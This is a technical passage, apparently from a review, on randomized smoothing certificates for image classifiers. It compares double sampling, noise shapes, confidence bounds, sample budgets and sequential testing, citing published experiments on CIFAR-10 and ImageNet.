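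The gain was much larger on Salman and colleagues' model, whose mistakes were concentrated on long noise vectors. When Li and colleagues smoothed that model with generalized Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. Training on the generalized noise improved the standard certificate but weakened the concentration of mistakes that double sampling exploits. Existing training methods all aim to raise the standard certificate, so Li and colleagues suggested designing methods that preserve this concentration.

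### The comparison with plain Gaussian noise

The table omits plain Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate, which Li and colleagues acknowledge did as well as their method or slightly better. Double sampling improved the certificates for generalized Gaussian noise but did not raise the best certified accuracy available at the time.

The 2022 results are also no longer competitive. The best double-sampling results in the table are 39.3% on ImageNet at radius 1.0 and 22.6% at radius 2.0. The diffusion-based model described in the section on mean and variance reached 51.6% and 25.5% with ordinary hard votes.

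*[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, a reproduction study by Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), allows a closer comparison of the two kinds of noise. They retrained the models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran the main experiments three times, but lacked the computing power for ImageNet. Most of their results were close to the originals. According to their summary, the CIFAR-10 results were within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, but one SmoothMix model reached only 60.5% at radius 0.25, compared with 64.7% in the original.

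In experiments with generalized Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, double sampling raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 16.4% to 20.2% for models trained with Gaussian augmentation, from 31.6% to 34.2% for those trained with Consistency, and from 33.0% to 35.8% for those trained with SmoothMix.

They also tested plain Gaussian noise. The next table gives the average certified radius at σ = 0.5, counting misclassified images as zero.

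| Training | Generalized noise, standard | Generalized noise, double sampling | Plain noise, standard | Plain noise, double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Consistency | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.658 |
| SmoothMix | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.691 |

Plain Gaussian noise with the standard certificate gives the largest average in every row. Its lead over double sampling with generalized noise is 8% to 12%. Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering when they started from models already trained against attacks, which raised all the averages.

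Double sampling lowered the averages under plain Gaussian noise because the second measurement adds almost nothing there but still uses half of the copies. When every copy agrees, 50,000 copies certify a radius of at most about 3.6σ, compared with 3.81σ for 100,000.

The same drawback probably explains why the SmoothMix average did not change under generalized noise. Double sampling certified more images at every listed radius from 0.5 to 1.5, so it must have certified fewer beyond 1.5, where the most confidently classified images matter. The CIFAR-10 experiments did not include the exception for unanimous votes.

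### Changing the shape of the noise again

Other noise distributions might suit double sampling better. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the squared length of the noise vector in the density's exponent with the length raised to a power η. They did this for both plain and generalized Gaussian noise, kept the average squared length fixed, and used a truncated copy of P as Q.

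For plain Gaussian noise, the power made almost no difference. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was between 21.5% and 21.6% for powers of 1, 2, 4 and 8. In high dimensions, the noise vectors have lengths close to σ√d for all of these powers, so the distributions are nearly interchangeable. Shu and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for the standard certificate that doesn't depend on η and approaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A) as the number of dimensions grows.

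The power of the generalized Gaussian noise strongly affected certified accuracy. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with double sampling. Every row uses the same base classifiers, which were trained with generalized Gaussian noise with η = 2.

| Noise | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized, η = 1 | 32.8% | 13.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Generalized, η = 2 (the 2022 method) | 35.2% | 18.8% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
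| Generalized, η = 4 | 36.4% | 20.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Generalized, η = 8 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain Gaussian | 38.0% | 21.5% | 11.4% | 10.1% |

The largest improvement over the 2022 method was 6.4 percentage points, at radius 3.25. But plain Gaussian noise did better still at every radius in the table, even though the models had been trained on generalized Gaussian noise.

The ranking follows the spread of the noise lengths. At σ = 0.5, the middle 90% of lengths runs from 113 to 270 for η = 2 and from about 141 to 234 for η = 8. Raising η makes the noise more like plain Gaussian noise, which improves the standard certificate but leaves less difference between short and long noise for the second measurement to detect. This is consistent with Shu and colleagues' finding that the relative gain from double sampling shrank as η increased.

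Their theory had favoured small values of the power η, because lowering η usually gives a larger guaranteed radius if a classifier never errs on noise below a certain length. Real classifiers do make such errors, and with the smallest power they tried on these models, 0.25, they certified no ImageNet images at radius 2.0.

The CIFAR-10 results also give a rough idea of how much the choice of Q matters. With η = 2 and a truncated copy, Shu and colleagues certified 5.5% of images at radius 2.0. Li and colleagues had certified 6.4% with a narrower copy on models trained with the same kind of noise, and 4.1% with the standard certificate.

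## How much noise queries can reveal in principle

The standard certificate protects large images less well than small ones. Its radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not depend on d, the number of values in the input, so a larger image has a larger radius only if p_A or σ is higher. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet with TinyImageNet, which contains ImageNet images at lower resolution. At σ = 0.5, the distribution of p_A over 1,000 test images was nearly the same for both.

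The same ℓ2 radius gives less protection on a larger image if the attacker may change every value slightly. The ℓ∞ norm measures a perturbation by its largest single change. When each of d values changes by e, the perturbation has ℓ∞ norm e and Euclidean (ℓ2) length e√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r protects against such attacks only up to e = r/√d. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a radius of 1.0 covers changes of up to 4.6 brightness levels out of 255 in every value. On ImageNet, where d is 150,528, it covers only 0.66 of a level, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

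Several groups proved in 2020 and 2021 that other kinds of noise do not solve the problem, and Ettedgui and colleagues review the results. Blum and colleagues showed that noise strong enough to certify high-dimensional images would leave the classifier useless. Kumar and colleagues found that for some classes of noise the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for the ℓ∞ norm. Yang and colleagues extended this to more kinds of noise, and Wu and colleagues proved an equivalent result for all spherically symmetric noise when p is above 2. Hayes had reached a similar conclusion with a looser bound based on the KL divergence.

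These proofs could mean that smoothing itself fails in high dimensions, or only that certificates fail when they use too little information about the base classifier. Li et al. and Ettedgui et al. both argued for the second interpretation in 2022 and proposed querying the base classifier under additional noise distributions.

### The gap to a perfect certificate

Ettedgui and colleagues compare every certificate with a perfect one, which is the lowest probability that the actual classifier's winning class has under any allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this number for a large network, but it is a useful theoretical benchmark because no certificate can guarantee more. The gap between a real certificate and the perfect one shows how much additional measurements could add.

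They calculated the shortfall for noise distributed uniformly over a ball. In their example, the base classifier returns the winning class everywhere except inside a cone whose tip is at x. The attacker's best move is straight along the cone's axis, which shifts the ball so that it loses some volume behind x and gains the same amount ahead. The certificate based on p_A alone must hold even if all the lost volume belonged to the winning class and none of the gained volume does. But any gained volume outside the cone does belong to the winning class, so a narrower cone, which means a more sharply curved boundary, makes the shortfall larger.

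In the extreme case the cone has no width, and the classifier returns the same class everywhere. Its true probability after any shift is 100%. For a ball of radius 1 and a perturbation of length 0.1, the certificate guarantees much less:

| Dimension d | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 3,072 | 0.6% |

Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so shifting the ball even a short distance leaves little overlap with its original position. In simulations by Ettedgui and colleagues, the shortfall became large for almost every cone angle as d grew.

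The table exaggerates the effect of dimension because it keeps the radius of the noise ball fixed, so each pixel gets less noise as the dimension grows. If the ball's radius grows as σ√d, the noise per pixel stays the same. The radius that p_A alone certifies for this constant classifier then stays at 1.35σ in any high dimension instead of collapsing, although the true radius is still infinite.

Ettedgui and colleagues argued that real networks have such gaps, because a larger ball of noise raised the winning class's probability for nearly half of the images in their CIFAR-10 test. To prove that such an increase reveals a gap, they compared the real classifier with a worst-case classifier that never returns the winning class outside the original ball. Enlarging the ball can only lower the worst-case classifier's probability of returning that class.

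But this proof doesn't cover every worst-case classifier. A classifier does as badly as possible after a shift if it returns the winning class in all of the volume that the ball loses and none of the volume that it gains. It can return any class outside the original and shifted balls. Suppose d is 100, the ball has radius 1, the perturbation has length 0.05 and p_A is 0.75. The shift replaces about 20% of the ball, so the certificate guarantees 55%, which is exactly what such a classifier reaches. If the classifier also returns the winning class everywhere outside the two balls, enlarging the radius to 1.04 raises the class's probability from 75% to 99%, because the larger ball has 50 times the volume and nearly all of the extra volume lies outside the other two.

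The certificate is already perfect for this classifier, despite the increase, so the CIFAR-10 result is only weak evidence that certificates for real networks can be improved. The cone example does not depend on that result.

### A radius that grows with √d

Double sampling gives a more positive result for classifiers with the concentration property. For their main theorem, Li and colleagues say that a base classifier has this property at x if it returns the correct class with probability one when plain Gaussian noise of length up to T is added to x. The noise has standard deviation σ, and T is the length that a fixed share of the noise vectors, such as half, do not exceed.

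For such a classifier they proved that, once d is large enough, double sampling certifies a radius of at least

0.02 σ√d.

This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ for images of any size. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no certified ℓ2 radius can grow faster than √d, because any two images are at most √d apart.

The theorem requires the smoothing distribution P to be a generalized Gaussian with k less than d/2 but no more than 15 below it, and Q to be P restricted to lengths up to T. The proof has four steps:

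- Q produces only noise on which the base classifier is correct, so q_A is 1.
- Ignoring p_A can only lower the guarantee. The worst-case classifier is then correct inside the ball of radius T around x and wrong everywhere else.
- After a perturbation of length r, the class's probability is the chance that a noisy copy of x + δ still lands in this ball. In high dimensions, the perturbation adds almost exactly r² to the squared distance from x.
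- T² is close to σ²d, which is also the average squared length of the noise under P. Under the generalized Gaussian, a minority of very long vectors raises this average, so the median squared length is lower. The prediction is safe as long as r² is smaller than the difference.

In the limit of large d, this argument gives a radius of

σ√d × √( 1 − median/mean ),

where the median and mean are those of the squared noise length. With the ImageNet setting of d − 2k = 8, the factor in front of σ√d is 0.29, so the constant of 0.02 in the theorem is very cautious. At d − 2k = 30, the largest value the theorem allows, the factor is still 0.15.

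Plain Gaussian noise cannot achieve this growth. Its squared lengths cluster so tightly around σ²d that their median and mean almost coincide. Li and colleagues proved a related result for a classifier that is correct on noise up to length T and wrong on all longer noise. If k stays constant as d grows, as it does for plain Gaussian noise (k = 0), then for any c > 0 a perturbation of length c√d changes the smoothed prediction once d is large enough. No certificate could cover that perturbation, because the smoothed classifier is vulnerable to it. The same reasoning applies whenever d − 2k grows without limit.

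For this classifier, the barrier is partly a limit on smoothing itself, so an extra measurement overcomes it only if the smoothing noise also changes.

Shu and colleagues extended the theorem to generalized Gaussian noise with power η below 2. They proved the same bound of 0.02σ√d for η = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/50. They also computed the best constant for each case and found that it grows as η falls, for almost all the values of d − 2k they tried. This follows from the limiting formula, because a smaller η spreads the lengths more widely and lowers the median relative to the mean. At d − 2k = 8, the factor rises from 0.29 for η = 2 to 0.43 for η = 1 and 0.59 for η = 1/2.

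Real classifiers favoured large values of η instead, as the previous section described, because they have the concentration property only approximately.

### Whether real classifiers meet the assumption

Taken literally, the concentration property is far too strong for a real network to satisfy. If a network mislabels one point, it normally mislabels a small region around that point, and Gaussian noise has a positive probability of landing in any such region. The property therefore rules out essentially all adversarial examples within distance T of x.

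On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, T is about 194. Many pairs of photographs are closer than this, because their pixel values differ by less than 0.5 in root-mean-square terms. The classifier would have to give the same label to all the photographs within that distance, whatever they showed, so it could not be accurate. Smoothing would also be unnecessary for a base classifier with this property, because it would already be robust out to 194, while the theorem guarantees only 3.9.

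Li and colleagues tested a weaker version of the property on ImageNet and concluded that it may hold for a significant portion of inputs. But a test on random noise can miss rare errors. Even if the classifier made no errors on 1,000 noise vectors, its error rate could still be as high as 0.7% at 99.9% confidence. An attacker could exploit errors far rarer than that. If all the errors lay beyond a flat boundary, a rate of 0.7% would put that boundary only about 2.5σ from x.

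A simulation also tested the theorem with q_A estimated from a finite sample. It used σ = 1, p_A = 0.6, and T equal to the median noise length, with the classifier right on all N copies drawn from Q. The lower confidence bound on q_A is then slightly below one. That small gap quickly suppressed the √d growth, but double sampling still certified more than the standard certificate, by a margin that grew with N.

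A flat boundary explains why the growth stops. Suppose the classifier is wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary at distance 3.81σ from x, in an unknown direction. Noise from Q is never much longer than σ√d, so fewer than 1 in 14,000 noisy copies cross the boundary. With N = 100,000, the confidence bound cannot rule out this classifier. Further errors on longer noise can lower its p_A to 0.6. A perturbation of 3.81σ toward the boundary then puts half of the noisy copies on the wrong side. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, however large the image is.

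The number of samples needed to raise this limit to a radius r grows roughly as exp(r²/(2σ²)). For the radius to grow as √d, the number of samples must therefore grow exponentially in d. Even the cautious bound of 0.02σ√d equals 7.8σ on ImageNet, and reaching that radius at 99.9% confidence would take at least 1.6 quadrillion noisy copies that all receive the same label.

Li and colleagues also ran a simulation that assumed exact probabilities but allowed some errors inside the ball, at a rate that shrank rapidly as d increased. The certified radius still grew with d, though more slowly than √d, so in principle the classifier doesn't have to be perfect for the radius to grow. But nobody could confirm such small error rates by sampling in practice.

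### Recovering the whole decision region

With exact probabilities, noise queries could do better still and reach the perfect certificate. Two theorems prove this in very different ways.

When there are two classes, the theorem of Li and colleagues needs only one additional distribution, Q, which must produce noise in every part of the winning class's decision region and nowhere else. Then q_A is 1, so the whole region belongs to the winning class. The probability that P's noise falls in the region equals p_A, so no other region belongs to that class. The two probabilities therefore determine the classifier except on a set of zero probability, and its response to any perturbation follows exactly. With C classes, the same argument needs C − 1 additional distributions.

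The interval classifier from the first section, for which p_A alone certified a radius of only 0.1, illustrates this. If Q is the same Gaussian noise with the interval removed, class 1 wins on every copy from Q. Exactly 54% of P's noise lies outside the interval, so the certified radius becomes infinite. If the probability under Q were estimated from 100,000 copies instead of known exactly, the radius would still be about 3.95.

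This works because the interval has a simple description. For a neural network, one can easily sample from the ideal Q by drawing from P and keeping the copies that the classifier assigns to the winning class. But the certificate also requires the density of Q at every point and the probability of its region after every possible shift, and anyone who could calculate those would already have the perfect certificate.

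Ettedgui and colleagues give a method that works without knowing the decision region in advance. For noise distributed uniformly over a cube, they cover the cube and all its shifted copies with a grid of small cells and query the base classifier with uniform noise in each cell. A cell counts toward the guarantee only if the winning class has probability one throughout it. Together, the counted cells give a lower bound on the class's probability after a perturbation. This bound approaches the true value as the cells shrink, provided the decision boundary is reasonably well behaved. For any desired precision, a finite number of noise distributions is enough.

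Mohapatra and colleagues showed earlier that the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at x, taken together, completely determine the smoothed classifier. Their approach takes infinitely many measurements and doesn't recover the base classifier. The grid does, so its measurements would also work for other kinds of smoothing noise.

The method is impractical because it needs too many cells. Cutting each axis into just two pieces gives 2^3072 cells on CIFAR-10, a number with 925 digits, and two pieces per axis would be far too coarse to trace a decision boundary. Each cell would also need enough samples to show that the classifier never returns another class there. The theorem shows that noise queries contain the necessary information, but not that collecting it is feasible.

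### What prior knowledge saves

The grid is so large because it must work for boundaries of almost any shape. If the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at x, its angle is the only unknown. Ettedgui and colleagues proved that two concentric uniform distributions are enough to find the angle, and therefore the perfect certificate. If the tip is some distance from x, that distance is found first, by enlarging the ball until the class's probability drops below one. They suggest that a similar approach might map the piecewise flat boundaries of ReLU networks, but they do not prove it.

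In high dimensions, random noise can easily miss a cone. On CIFAR-10, a cone whose sides are 85° from its axis is almost a half-space, but it contains only about one direction in 1.5 million. A test with 100,000 noisy copies would probably miss it, even though under Gaussian noise, moving the input about 4.8σ along the axis changes the smoothed prediction. At 60°, the cone contains fewer than one direction in 10¹⁹⁰.

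The prior knowledge must also be true. A certificate that assumes the decision boundary is a cone guarantees nothing if the boundary has another shape, and noise queries alone cannot establish the shape. Prior knowledge is safer when it comes from the model's design, as in the decision-tree certificates of Lee and colleagues.

### Fitting many multipliers

Even with a suitable set of noise distributions, someone has to find the worst-case classifier that matches all the measurements. Each measurement adds a multiplier to the rule in the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma. Ettedgui and colleagues identify three difficulties:

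- Estimating the probability of a high-dimensional region by simulation can take a very large number of samples.
- The quantities involved can be too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. In 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about e^(−1504).
- Each step in the search for the multipliers requires fresh estimates of these probabilities, and random errors in the estimates can mislead the search.

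The 2022 paper offers partial remedies. If the additional distributions are Gaussian and the smoothing noise is spherically symmetric, a two-dimensional simulation can replace the high-dimensional one, because only the component along the perturbation and the length of the rest matter. If all n distributions are uniform, the exact multipliers don't matter, and there are at most 2ⁿ candidate regions to check. The paper also suggests replacing the exact problem with an f-divergence relaxation. But it implements no certificate of this kind, and describes fitting the multipliers as the main remaining difficulty.

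The optimization is probably manageable for a few concentric distributions. The dual function is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one, and an imperfect search still gives a valid certificate, only a smaller one. Double sampling already solves the case of two multipliers using one-variable integrals.

A more basic limit is that concentric, spherically symmetric noise reveals only how the class's probability varies with the length of the noise. Let g(ℓ) be that probability at length ℓ, and suppose we know it exactly for every length. In high dimensions, a perturbation much shorter than the noise barely changes its length, and noise of length ℓ acts like Gaussian noise with standard deviation ℓ/√d. After a perturbation of length r, the worst-case probability is therefore approximately the average of

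Φ( Φ⁻¹(g(ℓ)) − r√d/ℓ )

over the lengths that P produces. Under plain Gaussian noise, nearly all lengths are close to σ√d. Unless the network's behaviour changes abruptly within that narrow range, g(ℓ) is close to p_A throughout it, and the formula reduces to the standard certificate. Adding more concentric distributions then gains almost nothing, however many there are and however well one fits the multipliers.

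Under plain Gaussian noise, a substantially larger radius therefore requires measurements that distinguish one direction from another. The gradient of the class probability distinguishes a single direction, and the cells of the grid distinguish all of them. Queries centred on other inputs could also help. Shu and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Cullen and colleagues that improves certificates by using neighbouring regions with the same predicted class.

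## What each extra statistic costs in samples

The number of model runs per input is limited, so new measurements may have to share samples with the existing ones. Each measurement also needs a confidence bound, which can fail. The usual budget is 100,000 runs, with a failure probability α of 0.1% for the whole certificate. The standard way to divide α is to use the union bound. The chance of at least one bound failing is at most the sum of the individual chances, even if the errors are related, so two bounds can each have a failure probability of 0.05%.

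### Samples cost more than confidence

When all n votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), which is close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n. Halving n doubles the gap between the bound and 1, but halving α widens it by only 10%, because the gap depends on the logarithm of α.

With 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ. Splitting α between two bounds lowers it to 3.79σ, while halving the samples lowers it to 3.64σ. Double sampling with an equal split does both, lowering the radius to 3.61σ. Dividing α among 1,000 bounds reduces the radius exactly as much as halving the samples, because it doubles ln(1/α) from ln(1,000) to ln(1,000,000).

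Almost all of this loss in radius occurs on confident inputs. If 70% of the votes go to the winning class, halving both the samples and α reduces the radius only from 0.512σ to 0.505σ. An extra measurement can easily make up for that, but the 0.2σ loss on the most confident inputs is harder to recover.

### Which confidence bound to use

The choice of confidence bound can matter more than how α is divided. The table gives the standard certified radius, in units of σ, for several observed vote shares. Each column uses 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

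| Share of votes | No sampling error | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 2.14 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.45 |
| 100% | no limit | 3.81 | 3.57 | 2.50 |

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band gives smaller certified radii because its half-width is about 0.0062 everywhere. Even when the votes are unanimous, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.9938, which limits the radius to 2.50σ.

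A fixed-width band is wider than necessary near 0 and 1. The standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which falls from 0.0016 at p = 0.5 to 0.0001 at p = 0.999, but the band keeps the width needed for shares near 0.5. Large radii come from shares near 0 and 1, where Φ⁻¹ magnifies errors. A small error in p changes the radius by about 2.5σ times the error at p = 0.5, and by about 300σ times the error at p = 0.999.

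Voráček describes how the width of a good binomial interval depends on p. The width shrinks like √(p(1 − p) ln(1/α)/n) when p is in the middle of its range, and much faster, like ln(1/α)/n, when p is close to 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson bound follows this pattern. The empirical Bernstein bound also adapts to p, but it is somewhat looser when all the copies are assigned the same class.

This is why separate Clopper–Pearson bounds beat the band in the earlier example with two score levels. Splitting α widens the bounds only slightly, so they remain competitive even with 100 levels. If each level gets an equal share of α, the error at a probability of one half is 0.0067, slightly worse than the band's 0.0062. At a level that every copy reaches, the error is only 0.00012.

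Liang tries to avoid splitting α between the top two classes by directly bounding the difference between their probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the relative improvement in certified accuracy was at most 1.2% at radii up to 2.0. Liang also reports the same accuracy, 53.8%, at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where the usual method certified nothing. That pattern is implausible, so the larger gains at those radii are weak evidence for the method.

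### Statistics from samples already drawn

The runner-up's votes, the variance of the scores and the score levels all come from noisy copies the model has already processed, so one only has to save more of its output. Using the mean, the variance and all the levels together doesn't require a further split of α, because a single Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band covers them all.

Choosing score levels or a reference value for the variance requires a separate pilot batch, but using 1,000 of the 100,000 copies for it lowers the largest certifiable radius by less than 0.01σ.

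The variance is rarely worth using once the score levels are available. Under Gaussian noise, the score-level certificate already makes the best use of the whole distribution of scores, and that distribution determines the variance. The variance certificate is mainly useful when comparing the noise distributions exactly takes too long.

A truncated copy of P also requires no new queries if its cut-off is fixed in advance. The largest certifiable radius is then 3.79σ, compared with 3.61σ under separate sampling.

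### Paying for a second distribution

A narrower copy of P does require its own queries in the published method. Li and colleagues split the queries equally between P and Q, which is simple but not necessarily best. The choice of split can make little difference. In the earlier ImageNet example, which used a truncated copy of P, the class wins on 70% of the copies from P and 95% of those from Q. Drawing 80,000 copies from P and 20,000 from Q leaves the certified radius at about 0.66σ, the same as an equal split, and raises the largest certifiable radius from 3.61σ to 3.73σ.

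Another way to save samples is to skip Q for inputs that don't need it, as Li and colleagues did on ImageNet when the first 50,000 votes were unanimous. They argue that this decision doesn't invalidate the pooled bound on p_A from all 100,000 votes, but the total failure probability depends on how much of α that bound uses. If it uses only the 0.05% reserved for p_A, the total stays within 0.1%. If it uses the full 0.1%, the total can reach about 0.15%, because the bound on q_A may fail in the runs where the first batch is not unanimous. Using 0.05% instead of 0.1% reduces the certified radius by only 0.02σ.

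### From 50,000 to 800,000 samples

More samples help double sampling most when the base classifier almost never errs on short noise. The next table extends the ImageNet example, with p_A = 0.7 and Q limited to noise shorter than the median. Double sampling splits the copies and α equally. The last two columns differ in how often the base classifier predicts the top class on copies from Q.

| Total copies | Standard certificate | Double sampling, 95% on Q | Double sampling, 100% on Q |
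|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.46σ | 0.65σ | 1.3σ |
| 100,000 | 0.47σ | 0.66σ | 1.4σ |
| 800,000 | 0.47σ | 0.68σ | 1.6σ |

At 95%, taking sixteen times as many samples increases the advantage over the standard certificate only from about 0.19σ to 0.20σ, because the shares are already known accurately. At 100%, the advantage grows from about 0.9σ to 1.1σ, because each extra agreeing vote from Q rules out slightly rarer errors.

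The experiments by Li and colleagues follow the same pattern. They tested Salman and colleagues' ImageNet model, whose errors are concentrated on long noise, with sample sizes from 200,000 to 800,000. The radius certified by double sampling kept growing with the sample size, while the standard radius barely changed. Their other models, trained on generalized Gaussian noise, have less concentrated errors and would probably gain less from a larger sample.

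### The gradient as a comparison

Estimating the gradient of the class probability also uses copies drawn from P, but it takes many more of them. In their appendix, Li and colleagues report that the published tests of gradient-based certificates used 200,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. The improvement over the standard certificate was still small, especially on ImageNet. Double sampling gave a visible improvement with 100,000 copies.

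This is only a rough comparison. The code for the gradient method was not public, so Li and colleagues relied on the method's published curves. The two improvements are also measured from different baselines, because the gradient method used plain Gaussian noise and double sampling used generalized Gaussian noise.

Estimating the gradient takes many samples largely because images have many pixels. A simple estimate averages the noise vectors of the copies that vote for the winning class and divides by a constant. Each of the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet image has its own sampling error. With p_A = 0.9 and 100,000 copies, the combined error has a length of about 1.2/σ, while the steepest possible gradient, that of a half-space, has a length of only 0.18/σ. Multiplying two independent estimates of the gradient cancels most of this error on average, but the remaining uncertainty still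 grows with the number of pixels.

Certificates therefore usually use only the gradient's length, which avoids estimating every coordinate accurately but discards the gradient's direction.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Often the question is only whether an input is robust at one chosen radius. Most inputs are far from the borderline, so 100,000 samples are more than they need. If the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the chance that an estimate from 1,000 samples falls below the threshold is about 2 in a billion.

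An ordinary confidence interval can't be checked repeatedly during sampling, because each check is another chance to fail. If 100,000 samples turn out to be too few, one can't draw more and recompute the interval, because the first attempt has used up the allowed failure probability α. Voráček solves both problems with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true probability at once with probability at least 1 − α, so sampling can stop at any time.

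One version computes an interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two. The check at 2^k samples receives α/(k(k + 1)), so the total never exceeds α, however long sampling continues. After 65,536 unanimous votes, the certified radius is 3.55σ, moderately smaller than the 3.71σ from an interval planned for exactly that many samples.

The other version uses the same kind of betting as Liang's bound on the mean score. It discards a possible value of p_A once imaginary bets against that value have multiplied the starting stake by 1/α. If the value were correct, the bets would be fair, and the chance of ever reaching that level would be at most α.

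Voráček compared both versions with a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes, from 100 to 120,000, and gives each a quarter of α. The table shows the average number of samples needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was certifiable at a given radius.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed sample sizes | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
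| Checks at powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Even with fewer samples, the chance of a false certificate is still at most α. Voráček also proved that the widths in the power-of-two version are the best possible up to a constant factor, so better statistical methods alone cannot reduce the number of samples much further.

The savings disappear if the aim is to measure the radius precisely. Narrowing the interval for p_A to a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 samples on average, twice the usual budget. A width of 0.03 took about 21,000.

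A confidence sequence could also reduce the number of samples that extra statistics require. One could sample from P until p_A alone is enough to decide whether an input can be certified, and sample from a second distribution only for the undecided inputs, with part of α reserved for that step. The fallback for unanimous votes on ImageNet is a simple step in this direction. Estimation with fewer samples also raises the standard for a new statistic, since a method that always draws 50,000 copies from Q must now be compared with one that often needs fewer than 3,000 in total.

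### Replacing the samples with an approximation

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, published in April 2026, goes further by running the network only once, on the clean image, instead of on noisy copies. It calculates how the network's internal features respond to small changes, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the logits under noise. A formula converts this into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. The method then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and uses a Clopper–Pearson bound on that share in the usual formula for R.

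This cut the time to certify an image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10, and from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The guarantee does not cover the smoothed network, although the paper presents it as formal. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. A theorem limits part of this difference when the logits vary little, but the limit contains an unknown constant and is not part of the radius calculation. The theorem also starts from the normal approximation, so it leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. That error could be large, because the linear approximation is meant for short noise vectors and CIFAR-10 noise at σ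 = 0.5 has a length of about 28.

The paper's results suggest that the approximation fails badly. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 certified 8.4% of images at radius zero, while the new method certified 85.4%. At radius zero, a correct prediction only needs p_A above one half, and 100,000 real votes would normally confirm any value above about 0.505. The supposed lower bound on p_A was therefore almost certainly too high for roughly three-quarters of the images.

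The same comparison supports Voráček's method. On networks trained with noise, betting gave certified accuracies within 0.6 percentage points of the standard procedure's at every listed radius. It took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, and its guarantee is rigorous.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* also reviews a 2024 method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the vote counts. The method takes only 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but it also lacks a formal guarantee. A fast prediction of p_A could still help decide which inputs are worth sampling, as long as the certificate uses real votes.

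### Costs and conditions for each statistic

The table compares the statistics under a fixed sampling budget. "None" means that the copies already drawn from P are enough.

| Statistic | Extra queries | Confidence split | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up probability | None | α/2 each if the top class is already fixed; otherwise one share per class or group | Votes are spread over several classes and p_A is small |
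| Variance of scores | None | One band for mean and variance, or α/2 each | Scores are steady and an exact comparison of the noise is too slow |
| Score levels | None | One band for all levels, or α/m for each of m levels | The classifier averages scores, and few copies score near zero |
| Class probability on short noise (truncated copy of P) | None if the cut-off is fixed in advance; half the budget in the published method | α/2 each | Noise lengths vary widely and errors occur mainly on long noise |
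| Class probability under a narrower copy of P | Half the budget in the published method; a smaller share may do | α/2 each | Noise lengths vary widely and errors become more common gradually |
| Gradient norm | No second distribution, but 200,000 to 1.25 million copies in published tests | α shared between p_A and the norm | The input has few dimensions, the sample is very large and the boundary is clearly curved |
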